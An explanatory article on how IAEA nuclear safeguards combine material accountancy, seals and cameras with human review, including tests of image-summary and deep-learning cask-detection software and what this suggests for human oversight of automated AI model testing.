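# Monitoring equipment and human judgment in IAEA nuclear safeguards, and what carries over to automated AI model testing

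## How nuclear safeguards work and who does what at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that a state uses its nuclear material and facilities as it has declared. Inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and storage sites, count and measure what they find, and compare it with the state's accounts. They leave cameras, seals and radiation detectors in place after each visit. IAEA staff later review what the equipment recorded, ask about anything that does not fit, and draw a conclusion about each state once a year.

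The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards.

### What a state takes on

A state without nuclear weapons meets that duty through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or anywhere under its control, solely to verify that none of the material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

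The state must therefore run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material, give the IAEA design information about each facility, report changes in its stocks and let inspectors in. If the state has reason to believe that more than an agreed amount of material is missing, or that a container or building has changed so that someone could have removed material, it must file a special report without delay. The information that the state and its plant operators report is called the declaration, and the rest of safeguards consists of testing it.

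The text also binds the IAEA, which must request only the information it needs, protect commercial secrets, avoid hampering the plants and carry out no more routine inspections than necessary. During these inspections, its staff may have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records.

The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, but routine inspections go only to places the state has already declared. After Iraq's hidden programme was uncovered in 1991, and then after the case of North Korea, the IAEA concluded that it had to look for undeclared material as well. Part of that work required new legal powers, and in May 1997, according to the IAEA, its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol to provide them. A state that adopts an Additional Protocol declares much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and trade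 in specialised equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places, in some cases at two hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples, such as cloth swipes of surfaces, which a laboratory examines for traces of uranium or plutonium.

As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only the nuclear material the state declared. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. The EU said in a June 2026 statement to the Board that the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it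 for another 63.

### What the IAEA is trying to detect

Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model agreement defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because unknown purposes count, the IAEA does not have to find a bomb, or even a plan for one, to conclude that material has been diverted.

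The IAEA sets numbers for both "significant quantity" and "timely." Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60% therefore reaches the threshold at about 42 kilograms of metal.

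Timeliness starts from an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material at the moment of diversion | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | the same | 1 to 3 weeks |
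| The same, inside irradiated fuel | the same | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The IAEA uses the figures to decide how often it must check. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

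### Why accounting ranks above cameras and seals

Paragraph 29 of the IAEA's model agreement treats material accountancy as "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Accountancy is bookkeeping backed by measurement. Containment and surveillance uses seals, cameras and similar devices to show whether anyone has moved material or tampered with it.

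The bookkeeping works area by area. A plant, or a part of one, forms a "material balance area", and at the end of each period the operator takes stock and strikes a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150 and ships 130. The books should show 420. If the measured stock comes to 419.4, then 0.6 kilograms are unaccounted for. A gap of that size may be well within the measurement error of the scales and chemical assays. A gap of 9 kilograms at the same plant would exceed a significant quantity and need an explanation. Inspectors verify the operator's figures by making their own measurements, checking the calibration of instruments and taking samples away for analysis.

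The ranking in paragraph 29 reflects what each method can prove. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification is a statement, for each material balance area, of the amount of material unaccounted for and the accuracy of that amount. Cameras and seals cannot supply that figure. An image of a cask crossing a hall shows that the cask moved, but not how much plutonium it held. A broken seal is evidence that a container may have been opened, but does not establish that anything was removed. The IAEA therefore holds that only verification of the material itself can finally resolve an anomaly from a camera or seal (an observation that does not fit the declaration and needs explaining). The IAEA (2014) kept this ranking when it was moving towards safeguards plans tailored to each state, and assured its members that accountancy, verified in the field, would stay at the core.

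Accountancy is limited by measurement uncertainty, though, which grows with the size of the plant. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A balance also comes only at the end of a period, perhaps months after a theft. Cameras and seals help with both problems because they can reveal that somebody opened a door or moved a container when nobody should have.

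The IAEA's model agreement allows it to use surveillance and containment measures, but it may install its own equipment and attach its seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", the detailed annexes that it negotiates with each state. The IAEA and the state must also agree on where to place cameras in a reactor hall, and the IAEA needs the state's agreement to send data to Vienna over a network.

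### Continuity of knowledge

Cameras and seals mainly preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that material the IAEA has already verified has not changed, so that nobody needs to measure it again.

For example, a windowless room with one door might hold 40 cans of plutonium oxide. Inspectors count and weigh the cans, measure a sample of them with a radiation detector, and check that the contents match the declaration. They then seal the door and point a camera at it. When they return three months later, they check that the seal is the one they attached and shows no sign of tampering, that the walls are sound, and that the images show no one entering. If so, the earlier measurements are still valid, and the inspectors can finish in hours instead of days.

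Now suppose that the camera fails for one night and the seal wire snaps. The cause may be harmless, such as a forklift catching the wire, but the IAEA no longer knows that there are 40 full cans in the room. Until it opens the door and measures again, it can vouch for the contents only up to the last good image. Where measuring again would be very difficult, as with spent fuel in a welded cask, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures at once so that the failure of one does not leave a gap in the record.

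### Who does what

Inspectors work in the operations divisions of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, which are organized by region, with a separate office for Iran. In the field, they examine records, measure material, attach and check seals, and review surveillance images. Under the IAEA's model agreement, they may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, so they must ask the operator if they need a container lifted. State officials may accompany them. The Director General proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. Repeated refusals that get in the way of inspections can go to the Board.

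Technical staff look after the equipment. Before a camera or detector goes into service, the IAEA validates its design, has specialists test it for security weaknesses and authorises it for a defined use. Technicians then install and service it. Many devices send or store "state of health" data, such as signs of malfunction or tampering. Technicians who spot these signs early can repair a device before it leaves a gap in the record.

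Analysts in Vienna study the information that inspectors do not collect themselves, such as satellite images, scientific publications, trade information and the state's own reports. Laboratory staff at Seibersdorf, outside the city, analyse the samples that inspectors collect. This work matters most for detecting undeclared activity, because the IAEA cannot install cameras or seals at a site it does not know about.

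A state evaluation group, a team of inspectors and analysts, assesses all the information the IAEA holds on one state and plans the verification. The group works out the technical routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity, estimates how long each would take, and chooses the measures to cover them and how often to apply each one. It gives the most attention to short routes through sensitive material. According to the IAEA, several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review the plan before the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. That official, Massimo Aparo as of November 2026, heads the department.

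He reports to the Director General, who runs the whole IAEA and answers to the Board of Governors. The Board is a political body made up of 35 member governments, but it makes the most serious decisions. Under paragraph 18 of the IAEA's model agreement, the Board can call on a state to take urgent action after a report from the Director General. Under paragraph 19, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to establish that diversion took place, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

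### The scale of the work

In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, in 191 states. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency showed these figures at its safeguards symposium in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

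The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, an average of about 38 inspectors on site worldwide on any given day. The IAEA says it carried out verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. The figures come from different years, but they have been fairly steady, and together they imply roughly eleven inspector-days per location per year and a visit about every five months. If all 1,400 cameras ran without a break, they would operate for over 12 million hours a year, compared with about 112,000 hours for inspectors working eight hours a day.

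The IAEA sends inspectors far more often to a plant that handles plutonium than to a hospital with a little shielding uranium, so averages hide large differences. Still, it could not meet a one-month detection goal across all its sites through visits alone. More money would not entirely solve the problem, because the IAEA's model agreement caps inspectors' time. For a reactor or a sealed store, the yearly maximum is calculated at one sixth of a working year, about two months of one person's time. Plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% have a more generous limit of 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, ordinary kilograms). A plant with a tonne of plutonium could have up to about 950 inspector-days a year, enough to keep two or three people there every day. A reactor cannot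 have that many, so cameras, seals and detectors cover the weeks between visits.

People are still involved at intervals, on site or in Vienna. They examine images, seals and plots of detector counts. They also decide whether to ask the operator about an odd event, whether the answer is good enough, and whether to refer the matter to the Director General and the Board. Software can run and grade tests of AI models with nobody present, so an international agreement on automatic testing would have to specify just as carefully when a person must examine a result or make a decision before the result goes further.

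## Reviewing camera images from a power reactor

Operators of power reactors keep spent fuel in a pool of water for several years, then move it to a store in heavy shielded containers called casks or flasks. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so the IAEA needs to know about every cask that comes near the pool. In a surveillance review, an inspector checks camera images of the hall around the pool, taken between visits, for safeguards-relevant events. These are any recorded events, expected or not, that bear on where nuclear material is or how the operator uses the plant.

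For example, four cameras at a reactor, each taking a picture every 10 minutes, produce 51,840 pictures in 90 days. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which develops review tools for inspectors, estimates that under 0.01% of such images are safeguards-relevant. That is at most about five pictures in this batch, roughly the number that would show a single flask passing through the hall once. The inspector has to find them and have good grounds for believing that there are no others.

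### The camera

The IAEA's current cameras belong to its Next Generation Surveillance System. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes a camera in a tamper-indicating housing, with a battery that keeps it running for long periods if the plant's power fails. A smaller protected module inside the housing holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret cryptographic keys, and has its own active tamper detection. Because everything sensitive is inside that module, outside contractors can replace other parts without making the images less trustworthy.

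The system encrypts and authenticates each picture. Encryption makes the picture unreadable to anyone without the key, which protects the plant's commercial and security secrets. To authenticate the picture, the camera uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from it, and the IAEA's software later checks that signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the picture since it was signed, which protects the IAEA against tampering.

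A valid signature shows which camera took a picture and that nobody has changed the picture since. The scene itself could still be faked, because the camera would also sign a picture of a photograph propped up in front of its lens. The IAEA's 2011 equipment manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, lists a laser range finder, then under development, to counter this kind of tampering.

The camera stores its pictures locally. An inspector can collect them during a visit, or the system can send them to the IAEA in Vienna by what specialists call remote data transmission. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine use of remote data transmission in the United Arab Emirates at light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Without a network link, a fault can go unnoticed until the next visit, as happened with the camera blackouts that Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) cites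 from a 2005 internal IAEA audit.

### How the interval decides what the camera can miss

The cameras take still pictures because these use less battery power than continuous film and are easier to process and analyse, according to Gabor Hadfi, who headed the IAEA's surveillance team when Fournier interviewed him. The interval between pictures can be from one second to ten minutes or more. The IAEA manual requires a fixed interval to be well below the shortest time in which someone could remove the item. The interval should also be short enough to give at least two pictures of any move, so the inspector can see which way the item went.

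If a camera takes a picture every 10 minutes and a movement can start at any moment, an object in view for 4 minutes has a 40% chance of appearing in a picture. An object in view for 15 minutes is certain to appear in at least one picture and has a 50% chance of appearing in two. An object must stay in view for at least 20 minutes to be certain of appearing twice.

A movement between two pictures can still leave a trace. If a flask stood by the pool at 10:00 and is gone at 10:10, the two pictures differ even though neither shows the flask moving. An event leaves no trace only if the scene looks the same in the next picture, for example because someone brought an object in and took it out again between pictures, or swapped it for a lookalike.

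Spent fuel is hard to move in ten minutes because it needs a crane. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* (Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, 2018) reports that moving one cask from the pool to dry storage can take one to two weeks. A ten-minute interval between pictures is therefore reasonable for the operation as a whole, although a quick step, such as a flask passing through a hatch, may appear in one picture or none. The IAEA sets shorter intervals in enrichment plants.

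Shorter intervals mean more pictures to review. At one picture a second, the four cameras in the example would produce about 31 million in 90 days. Alternatively, the current system can take a picture when an electronic seal opens or another sensor gives a signal, which catches brief movements without filling the record with pictures of an empty hall. This also helps because someone who learns the timing of a fixed interval can plan around it. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2021) recounts that some of the IAEA's film cameras in the 1970s could take pictures at random intervals.

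### What the software checks first

The review software first decrypts the pictures, checks their signatures, and looks for missing and black images. Richter calls this the technical review because it concerns how well the equipment worked rather than what happened in the hall. In the example, each camera should deliver 12,960 pictures. If one delivers 12,942 and the 18 missing pictures are consecutive, the camera has a gap of about three hours.

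Black images matter as much as missing ones. If a lamp fails, a working camera can record only black images, and the IAEA manual warns that a loss of light will eventually make the surveillance inconclusive. Software can time such a gap to within one interval between images, but it cannot determine whether the gap matters. To judge that, the inspector has to know whether a second camera or a seal covered the same route, and whether anyone could have moved a flask in three hours. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge.

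Next, the software looks for changes in "areas of interest", which the inspector has drawn on a reference picture around places such as the hatch and the edge of the pool. According to Blunsden and Versino's *VideoZoom* (2011), the software compares the average brightness inside each area with the average in the next picture. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flags the picture for the inspector.

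Suppose a dark flask fills a fifth of the area the inspector drew around the hatch and is 60 steps darker than the floor on a 256-step brightness scale. The area's average brightness falls by 12 steps, so software with a threshold of 5 would flag the picture. If the inspector had drawn the area ten times larger, the flask would fill only a fiftieth of it, the average would fall by 1.2 steps, and the software would not flag the picture. If the area is too small or in the wrong place, the software misses whatever happens outside it.

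The review therefore depends on knowledge of the plant before the software flags anything. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) notes that setting the areas properly takes specific knowledge of the process and the surroundings. The Joint Research Centre adds that the method can work well for regular operations but not for irregular ones, which may take place where nobody thought to draw an area. This limitation matters because the system is meant to detect diversion.

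Still, Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20 compared with a fixed interval. A similar cut during review would reduce the 51,840 pictures to about 2,600. The reduction is smaller when the hall is busy, because people, cranes and lamps also change the scene. The first device of this kind, a film scanner that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed around 1981, copied each changed scene to a video disc. In busy halls it often filled the disc, and the review stopped.

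### What the inspector decides

A flagged picture shows only that something changed, so the inspector has to recognise what it was and work out whether it fits a sequence. In the reactor that Blunsden and Versino describe, a flask enters through a hatch, goes to a decontamination area and then into the pool. It leaves by the same route in reverse. The inspector records four events: hatch entry, pool entry, pool exit and hatch exit.

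She then compares the sequence with the operator's declaration. Suppose the operator declared that one flask in the illustrative batch arrived on day 30 and left with spent fuel on day 37. The inspector finds the hatch entry, the pool entry and the pool exit, but no hatch exit. The flask may still be in the decontamination area, or it may have passed through the hatch between two pictures or while the lamp was out. The operator may have written down the wrong date, or the flask may have left by another route.

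A single picture can't show which of these explanations is right. The inspector can look at later pictures of the decontamination area, where a flask that never left should still be standing, and check a second camera on the far side of the hatch. Radiation detectors can also help. Fournier notes that inspectors often read their data alongside the pictures to see what caused a change in radiation. Software could apply a rule that each entry needs an exit, but it takes someone who knows the plant to say which innocent explanations are plausible there.

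She uses the same kind of knowledge to decide what to look for. Cui (2019), in *Safeguards Technology Development Program Annual Report of FY 2018*, listed tasks at light-water reactors that image-recognition software might take over. For loading a cask, the list included movements of the cask and of the bridge in the reactor hall. For a refuelling shutdown, it added objects going in and out of the hatch, and fuel assemblies under water. An inspector who did not know that the reactor was shut down for refuelling could mistake ordinary traffic through the hatch for something suspicious.

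The review produces a written report. The inspector labels each relevant picture, usually from a standard list that includes "other", and the report lists the labels in chronological order so that she can check the sequence of events for gaps. Inspectors told Blunsden and Versino that in real reviews they frequently reword the standard labels to add detail. If the sequence matches the declaration and the record has no important gaps, the pictures support the declaration. A gap that nothing else covers leaves the review inconclusive. An undeclared cask movement is an anomaly.

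### A test of image summaries

Blunsden and Versino, of the Joint Research Centre, built a prototype called VideoZoom to address the problem of areas of interest. It detects changes anywhere in the picture. There are too many to view one by one, so the software groups successive pictures into summaries, each showing several movements on one background. It starts a new summary when a later change would cover an earlier one. The inspector sees the summaries in chronological order, like a storyboard, and can zoom in on any of them, down to the original pictures.

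In November 2011, three inspectors from the European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspectorate under the Euratom treaty, tried the prototype on five sets of real surveillance pictures. Each set covered several months at one of two plant areas. One inspector reviewed all five sets, and the others had time for only two. The researchers also ran the official review software on the same pictures, with areas of interest set around the hatch and the pool, and counted what it flagged.

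| Set | Pictures | Events to find | Flags from official software | VideoZoom summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20,160 | 34 | 577 | 292 |
| A2 | 15,661 | 2 | 179 | 85 |
| A4 | 16,022 | 1 (planted) | 701 | 450 |
| B1 | 16,020 | 62 | 986 | 418 |
| B2 | 15,446 | 23 | 471 | 233 |

Over the five sets, the official software raised 2,914 flags for 121 ordinary events, or about 24 per event. VideoZoom produced 1,478 summaries, about half as many items. This does not show that VideoZoom halves the work, because inspectors looked at more pictures than there were summaries and nobody timed them on the official software. For set A1, the three inspectors using VideoZoom viewed between 477 and 679 pictures, compared with 577 flags from the official software, and took between 39 and 62 minutes. All three reviewed that set accurately.

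Set A4 was the most revealing. The researchers had pasted a flask into the scene where no flask should have been, outside the usual areas of interest, and had not told the inspectors. According to Blunsden and Versino, the official software would never have shown it. Two of the three inspectors found the flask and reported it. The third opened the right summary and examined the original pictures but recorded nothing, and the researchers could not establish why. That inspector finished the set in 12 minutes, while the other two took 55 and 95.

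One planted flask and three inspectors are far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss things, and Blunsden and Versino considered the group too small for statistical conclusions. But the case shows two ways of missing an event. The official software would not have shown the flask because of where someone had drawn a box. One inspector using VideoZoom had the flask on screen but did not report it. Better software can fix the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy, such as a second reader or a rule that reviewers write down why they dismissed an unusual object.

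The table also suggests that the 0.01% figure is only a rough guide. The five sets contain 122 events in 83,309 pictures, about 0.15%, and each event appears in at least one picture. At that rate, the illustrative batch would have about 76 relevant pictures instead of five. The researchers may have picked some sets because they contained many events, and sets A2 and A4 come close to the official figure. The share of relevant pictures evidently depends on how often a plant moves fuel.

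A group of IAEA inspectors later tried VideoZoom too. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* calls their results "promising". The Joint Research Centre has since been working to build VideoZoom into the official review software that the IAEA and Euratom use.

### Workload and the change of software

The reviews in the 2011 test took 10 to 95 minutes each, but real reviews can take much longer. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021), a paper led by IAEA staff, reports that inspectors at some facilities spend an average of several person-days on one month of footage. Even two days a month would come to 24 working days a year for one plant, more than twice the roughly eleven days that inspectors spend on average in the field at each location.

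Transfers of spent fuel to dry storage are among the slowest to review. Inspectors told Cui and colleagues that they work under pressure to finish and must follow a cask from camera to camera for days, through a hall full of people, cranes and other containers. The researchers describe this visual work as prone to error. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) point out that light-water reactors and CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design, are a particularly large burden because so many are under safeguards.

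For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed camera images with the General Advanced Review Station Software (GARS). It played pictures back much like an ordinary media player, and it could decrypt them, check their authenticity, enhance them, flag scene changes and show several cameras at once. Its makers designed it for an older generation of cameras and later adapted it to read pictures from the new ones. But the IAEA told Cui's team around 2018 that GARS made little use of the new cameras' features and could hardly combine pictures with data from other sensors.

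Its successor, Next Generation Surveillance Review, plays synchronised pictures from both old and new cameras. An inspector following the flask in the example could arrange the views along its route and see the hatch, the decontamination area and the pool at the same moment. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, list other changes:

- better motion detection
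- access to the technical data that each camera records along with its pictures
- the option to save a half-finished review and return to it
- fuller reports, for both the technical review and the search for events

IAEA inspectors who tried the new software in acceptance tests expected it to shorten reviews significantly. Most of its changes make it easier to follow an object and write up what happened, but the inspector still decides what the object is. Machine learning has begun to automate some of that judgment. A tool for Euratom inspectors can cut the number of events for close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes software at the IAEA that recognises cask movements and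 enters them in a draft report for the inspector to interpret.

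## Software that finds spent fuel casks in camera images

Software that only compares brightness flags a passing forklift as readily as a cask of spent fuel. Recognising the cask takes machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Two US national laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, were working on this for the IAEA's cameras by 2018, and by August 2025 the IAEA had authorised such software at seven facilities in Canada. The software also drafts part of the inspector's report, so its mistakes can end up in the report.

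### Training on a few hundred pictures

Cui and colleagues started from a neural network called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). YOLO processes the whole picture once and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "cask" and a confidence score. Older detectors first proposed thousands of regions where an object might be and then examined each one. The researchers hoped YOLO would be fast enough to run on inspectors' laptops.

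Networks like this usually need thousands of labelled pictures, which nuclear plants can rarely supply because operators protect commercial secrets. The IAEA was also reluctant to let outsiders train software on its data. The team therefore started with a network that already recognised everyday objects such as dogs and cars. They kept what it had learned about edges and simple shapes, and retrained the parts that recognise particular objects. To do this, they took and labelled about 650 pictures of containers at their own test sites. They used white drums in place of casks and a concrete vault in place of the fuel pool.

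In a waste-packaging hall at Brookhaven, the network achieved a mean average precision, the usual measure for such software, of about 81%. The score depended partly on how exactly people had drawn the boxes in the labelled pictures.

### The 2021 test on real surveillance pictures

By 2021, the IAEA and the two laboratories had moved on to images from real plants. Thomas and colleagues collected 2,384 pictures from 23 cameras in five nuclear facilities and marked the spent fuel casks by hand. They trained the YOLOv3 network on about 1,900 pictures and tested it on 475 others chosen at random. It reached a mean average precision of 92.9%, and networks trained on fewer pictures did nearly as well.

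That figure does not mean that the software found 92.9% of the casks. It combines two quantities:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the software drew

recall = correct boxes ÷ all casks in the pictures

Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box lets the software find more casks, which raises recall, but also produces more false alarms, which lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision averages that area over all the kinds of object the software detects.

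Suppose the test pictures contain five casks and the software draws six boxes, ranked by confidence. The first, second, fourth and fifth boxes are correct, and one cask has no box. Precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, and the missed cask counts as zero, so the average over the five casks is 0.71. A score of 0.929 therefore means that the software missed few casks and mostly ranked correct boxes above wrong ones. It does not measure how many false alarms the software would raise at the threshold an inspector would use.

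The random split between training and test pictures also makes the task easier than it would be at a new plant. Each camera supplied an average of about 104 pictures, with about 83 used for training and 21 for testing. Almost every test picture would have shown the same walls, lamps and probably type of cask as dozens of training pictures. Software can do well on this test by learning what a cask looks like in those 23 camera views. Cui's team had already warned that backgrounds differ greatly between facilities and that casks vary in size, colour and shape. A harder test would train the network on four facilities and test it on the fifth.

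We can infer even less from the result about how the software would handle an unexpected act. Someone secretly removing fuel might use an unfamiliar container or cover a familiar one, and we cannot tell from 475 pictures of known casks whether the software would notice. Thomas and colleagues had also begun to explore a network that learns without labels and flags unexpected behaviour, and they called the early results promising.

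### One false alarm in a hundred

The 2021 team chose its pictures to show casks, whereas a camera in a reactor hall mostly records scenes without one. Take the illustrative batch of 51,840 pictures, about five of them relevant. Suppose the software finds all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

51,835 × 0.01 ≈ 518 false flags

The inspector receives 523 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is relevant. Recognizing every cask would not reduce the false flags, because they come from the many pictures without casks. The software would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 to cut the false flags to five. At a busier plant with 76 relevant pictures, about one flag in eight would be relevant at the 1% false-alarm rate.

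Still, 523 flags are far fewer than the roughly 2,600 that change detection might leave. False flags also tend to occur in consecutive images. A drum that resembles a cask and stays in view for a day produces 144 flags at ten-minute intervals, but an inspector can dismiss them together if the software groups them.

Another remedy would be to flag an object only if it appears in two successive pictures. This would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only if false alarms in successive pictures were independent, and they aren't, because the drum that triggered the first is still there ten minutes later. The rule would also miss a flask that appeared in only one picture as it passed through the hatch. Misses also cluster, because a network that fails to recognise an unusual cask in one picture will probably fail in the next four as well.

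### The system for CANDU reactors

The IAEA built its working system around CANDU reactors, whose cask transfers are especially laborious to review. Canada has 19 of these reactors (Kanasewich, *Canada’s Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*). The developers asked inspectors what they needed, then trained networks to recognise casks moving from the spent fuel ponds to dry storage (Thomas and colleagues, 2024).

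One practical obstacle was waiting time. An inspector who started the networks only when she opened a review might have to wait a long time for the results. In a follow-up to the 2021 test, Thomas and colleagues had proposed processing the pictures as they reached headquarters, and the 2024 system works this way:

1. Cameras send their pictures to the IAEA over a network.
2. Dedicated servers run the trained networks on the pictures automatically.
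3. The review software shows the detected events as flags when the inspector opens the review.
4. The software creates a report template and fills in a list of predefined safeguards-relevant activities.
5. The inspector analyses and interprets the events.

In tests, the software's detection accuracy was "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. But motion detection is easy to beat because it raises so many flags for each event. Comparing the software with inspectors who reviewed the same images unaided would better show whether it misses anything.

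By August 2025, the IAEA had validated the software for one facility in Japan as well as the seven in Canada. It reported a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spent on review. Authorising the software one facility at a time is sensible given the weakness of the 2021 test, because success in one hall is poor evidence of success in another. It also slows expansion, and plants need suitable cameras before they can use the software. In the year to June 2025, a joint project with Canada to put more safeguards equipment at CANDU reactors finished installing cameras at one site. Talks about equipment, costs and funding at other facilities were continuing.

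The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has taken a different approach. In *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023) argued that review tasks vary so much between types of facility that developers must tune the software to each task. Labelling large image sets for every task would take too much effort, and the inspectorates cannot send such sensitive images to outside contractors.

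The centre's tool, Next Generation Model Trainer, therefore trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026), Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues describe how the tool attaches a small classifier to a large, already trained vision network. The classifier answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a flask is at the hatch. To reduce the inspector's labelling work, the tool selects the pictures whose labels would improve the model most and copies each of the inspector's labels to similar pictures.

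A model used on only one camera does not have to work in an unfamiliar hall, but if it covers only the hatch, it would miss a flask anywhere else, such as the one planted in the 2011 test of image summaries. The IAEA plans to add the tool to its own review software to complement its existing object detection. The addition will help most if the two methods fail on different images.

### From searching to confirming

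The new software prefills an inspector's report with a list of events that she would otherwise have to find in the pictures and write up herself. The list might show a cask leaving the pond on day 37, and she opens the picture to accept, correct or delete the entry. This is quicker, and she can see whether there is a cask in the box marked in the picture without knowing how the network works. Events that the software missed are harder to catch, because she has no entry to check.

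The operator's declaration exposes some of these omissions:

| Operator's declaration | Draft report | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the movement | Lists the movement | Agreement, which she confirms from the picture |
| Lists the movement | Omits it | A mismatch, so she searches the pictures |
| Omits the movement | Lists it | A mismatch: a false alarm or an undeclared movement |
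| Omits the movement | Omits it | Agreement, with nothing to prompt a search |

The bottom row shows how a diversion would look if the software missed it. The declaration and the draft would match, so the inspector would see no sign of a problem in the review. The inspector could catch the diversion only by looking at pictures the software did not flag, or by using evidence from another source, such as a seal or a radiation detector.

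Euratom's experience gives an idea of how much checking that would take. Euratom uses the model trainer, and with the cut from 700 events to 11, inspectors no longer examine the other 689 closely. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds "everything that matters" and that each model goes through lengthy testing with inspectors.

Suppose an inspector checked this at one plant by examining a random 100 of the 689 events. If 19 of the 689 were relevant, her sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If only one were relevant, she would miss it about 85% of the time. A sample of this size can therefore reveal that a model fails often, but it would probably miss a single hidden cask.

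A template that lists only predefined activities has no entry for something nobody anticipated, so the inspector has to notice it and add it herself.

### The limit the IAEA has set

In January 2025, the IAEA's Department of Safeguards invited 30 outside experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop on AI. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, lists reviewing surveillance footage among the tasks where AI already brings gains. It adds that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

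The second half of that limit is stricter than a rule that a human must decide. An official who merely approved a conclusion recommended by software would satisfy such a rule but breach the IAEA's limit. The prefilled report complies with the limit because the software lists events at one plant and does not suggest what they imply about the state. The limit is also relevant to the claim that software produced the IAEA's findings on Iran.

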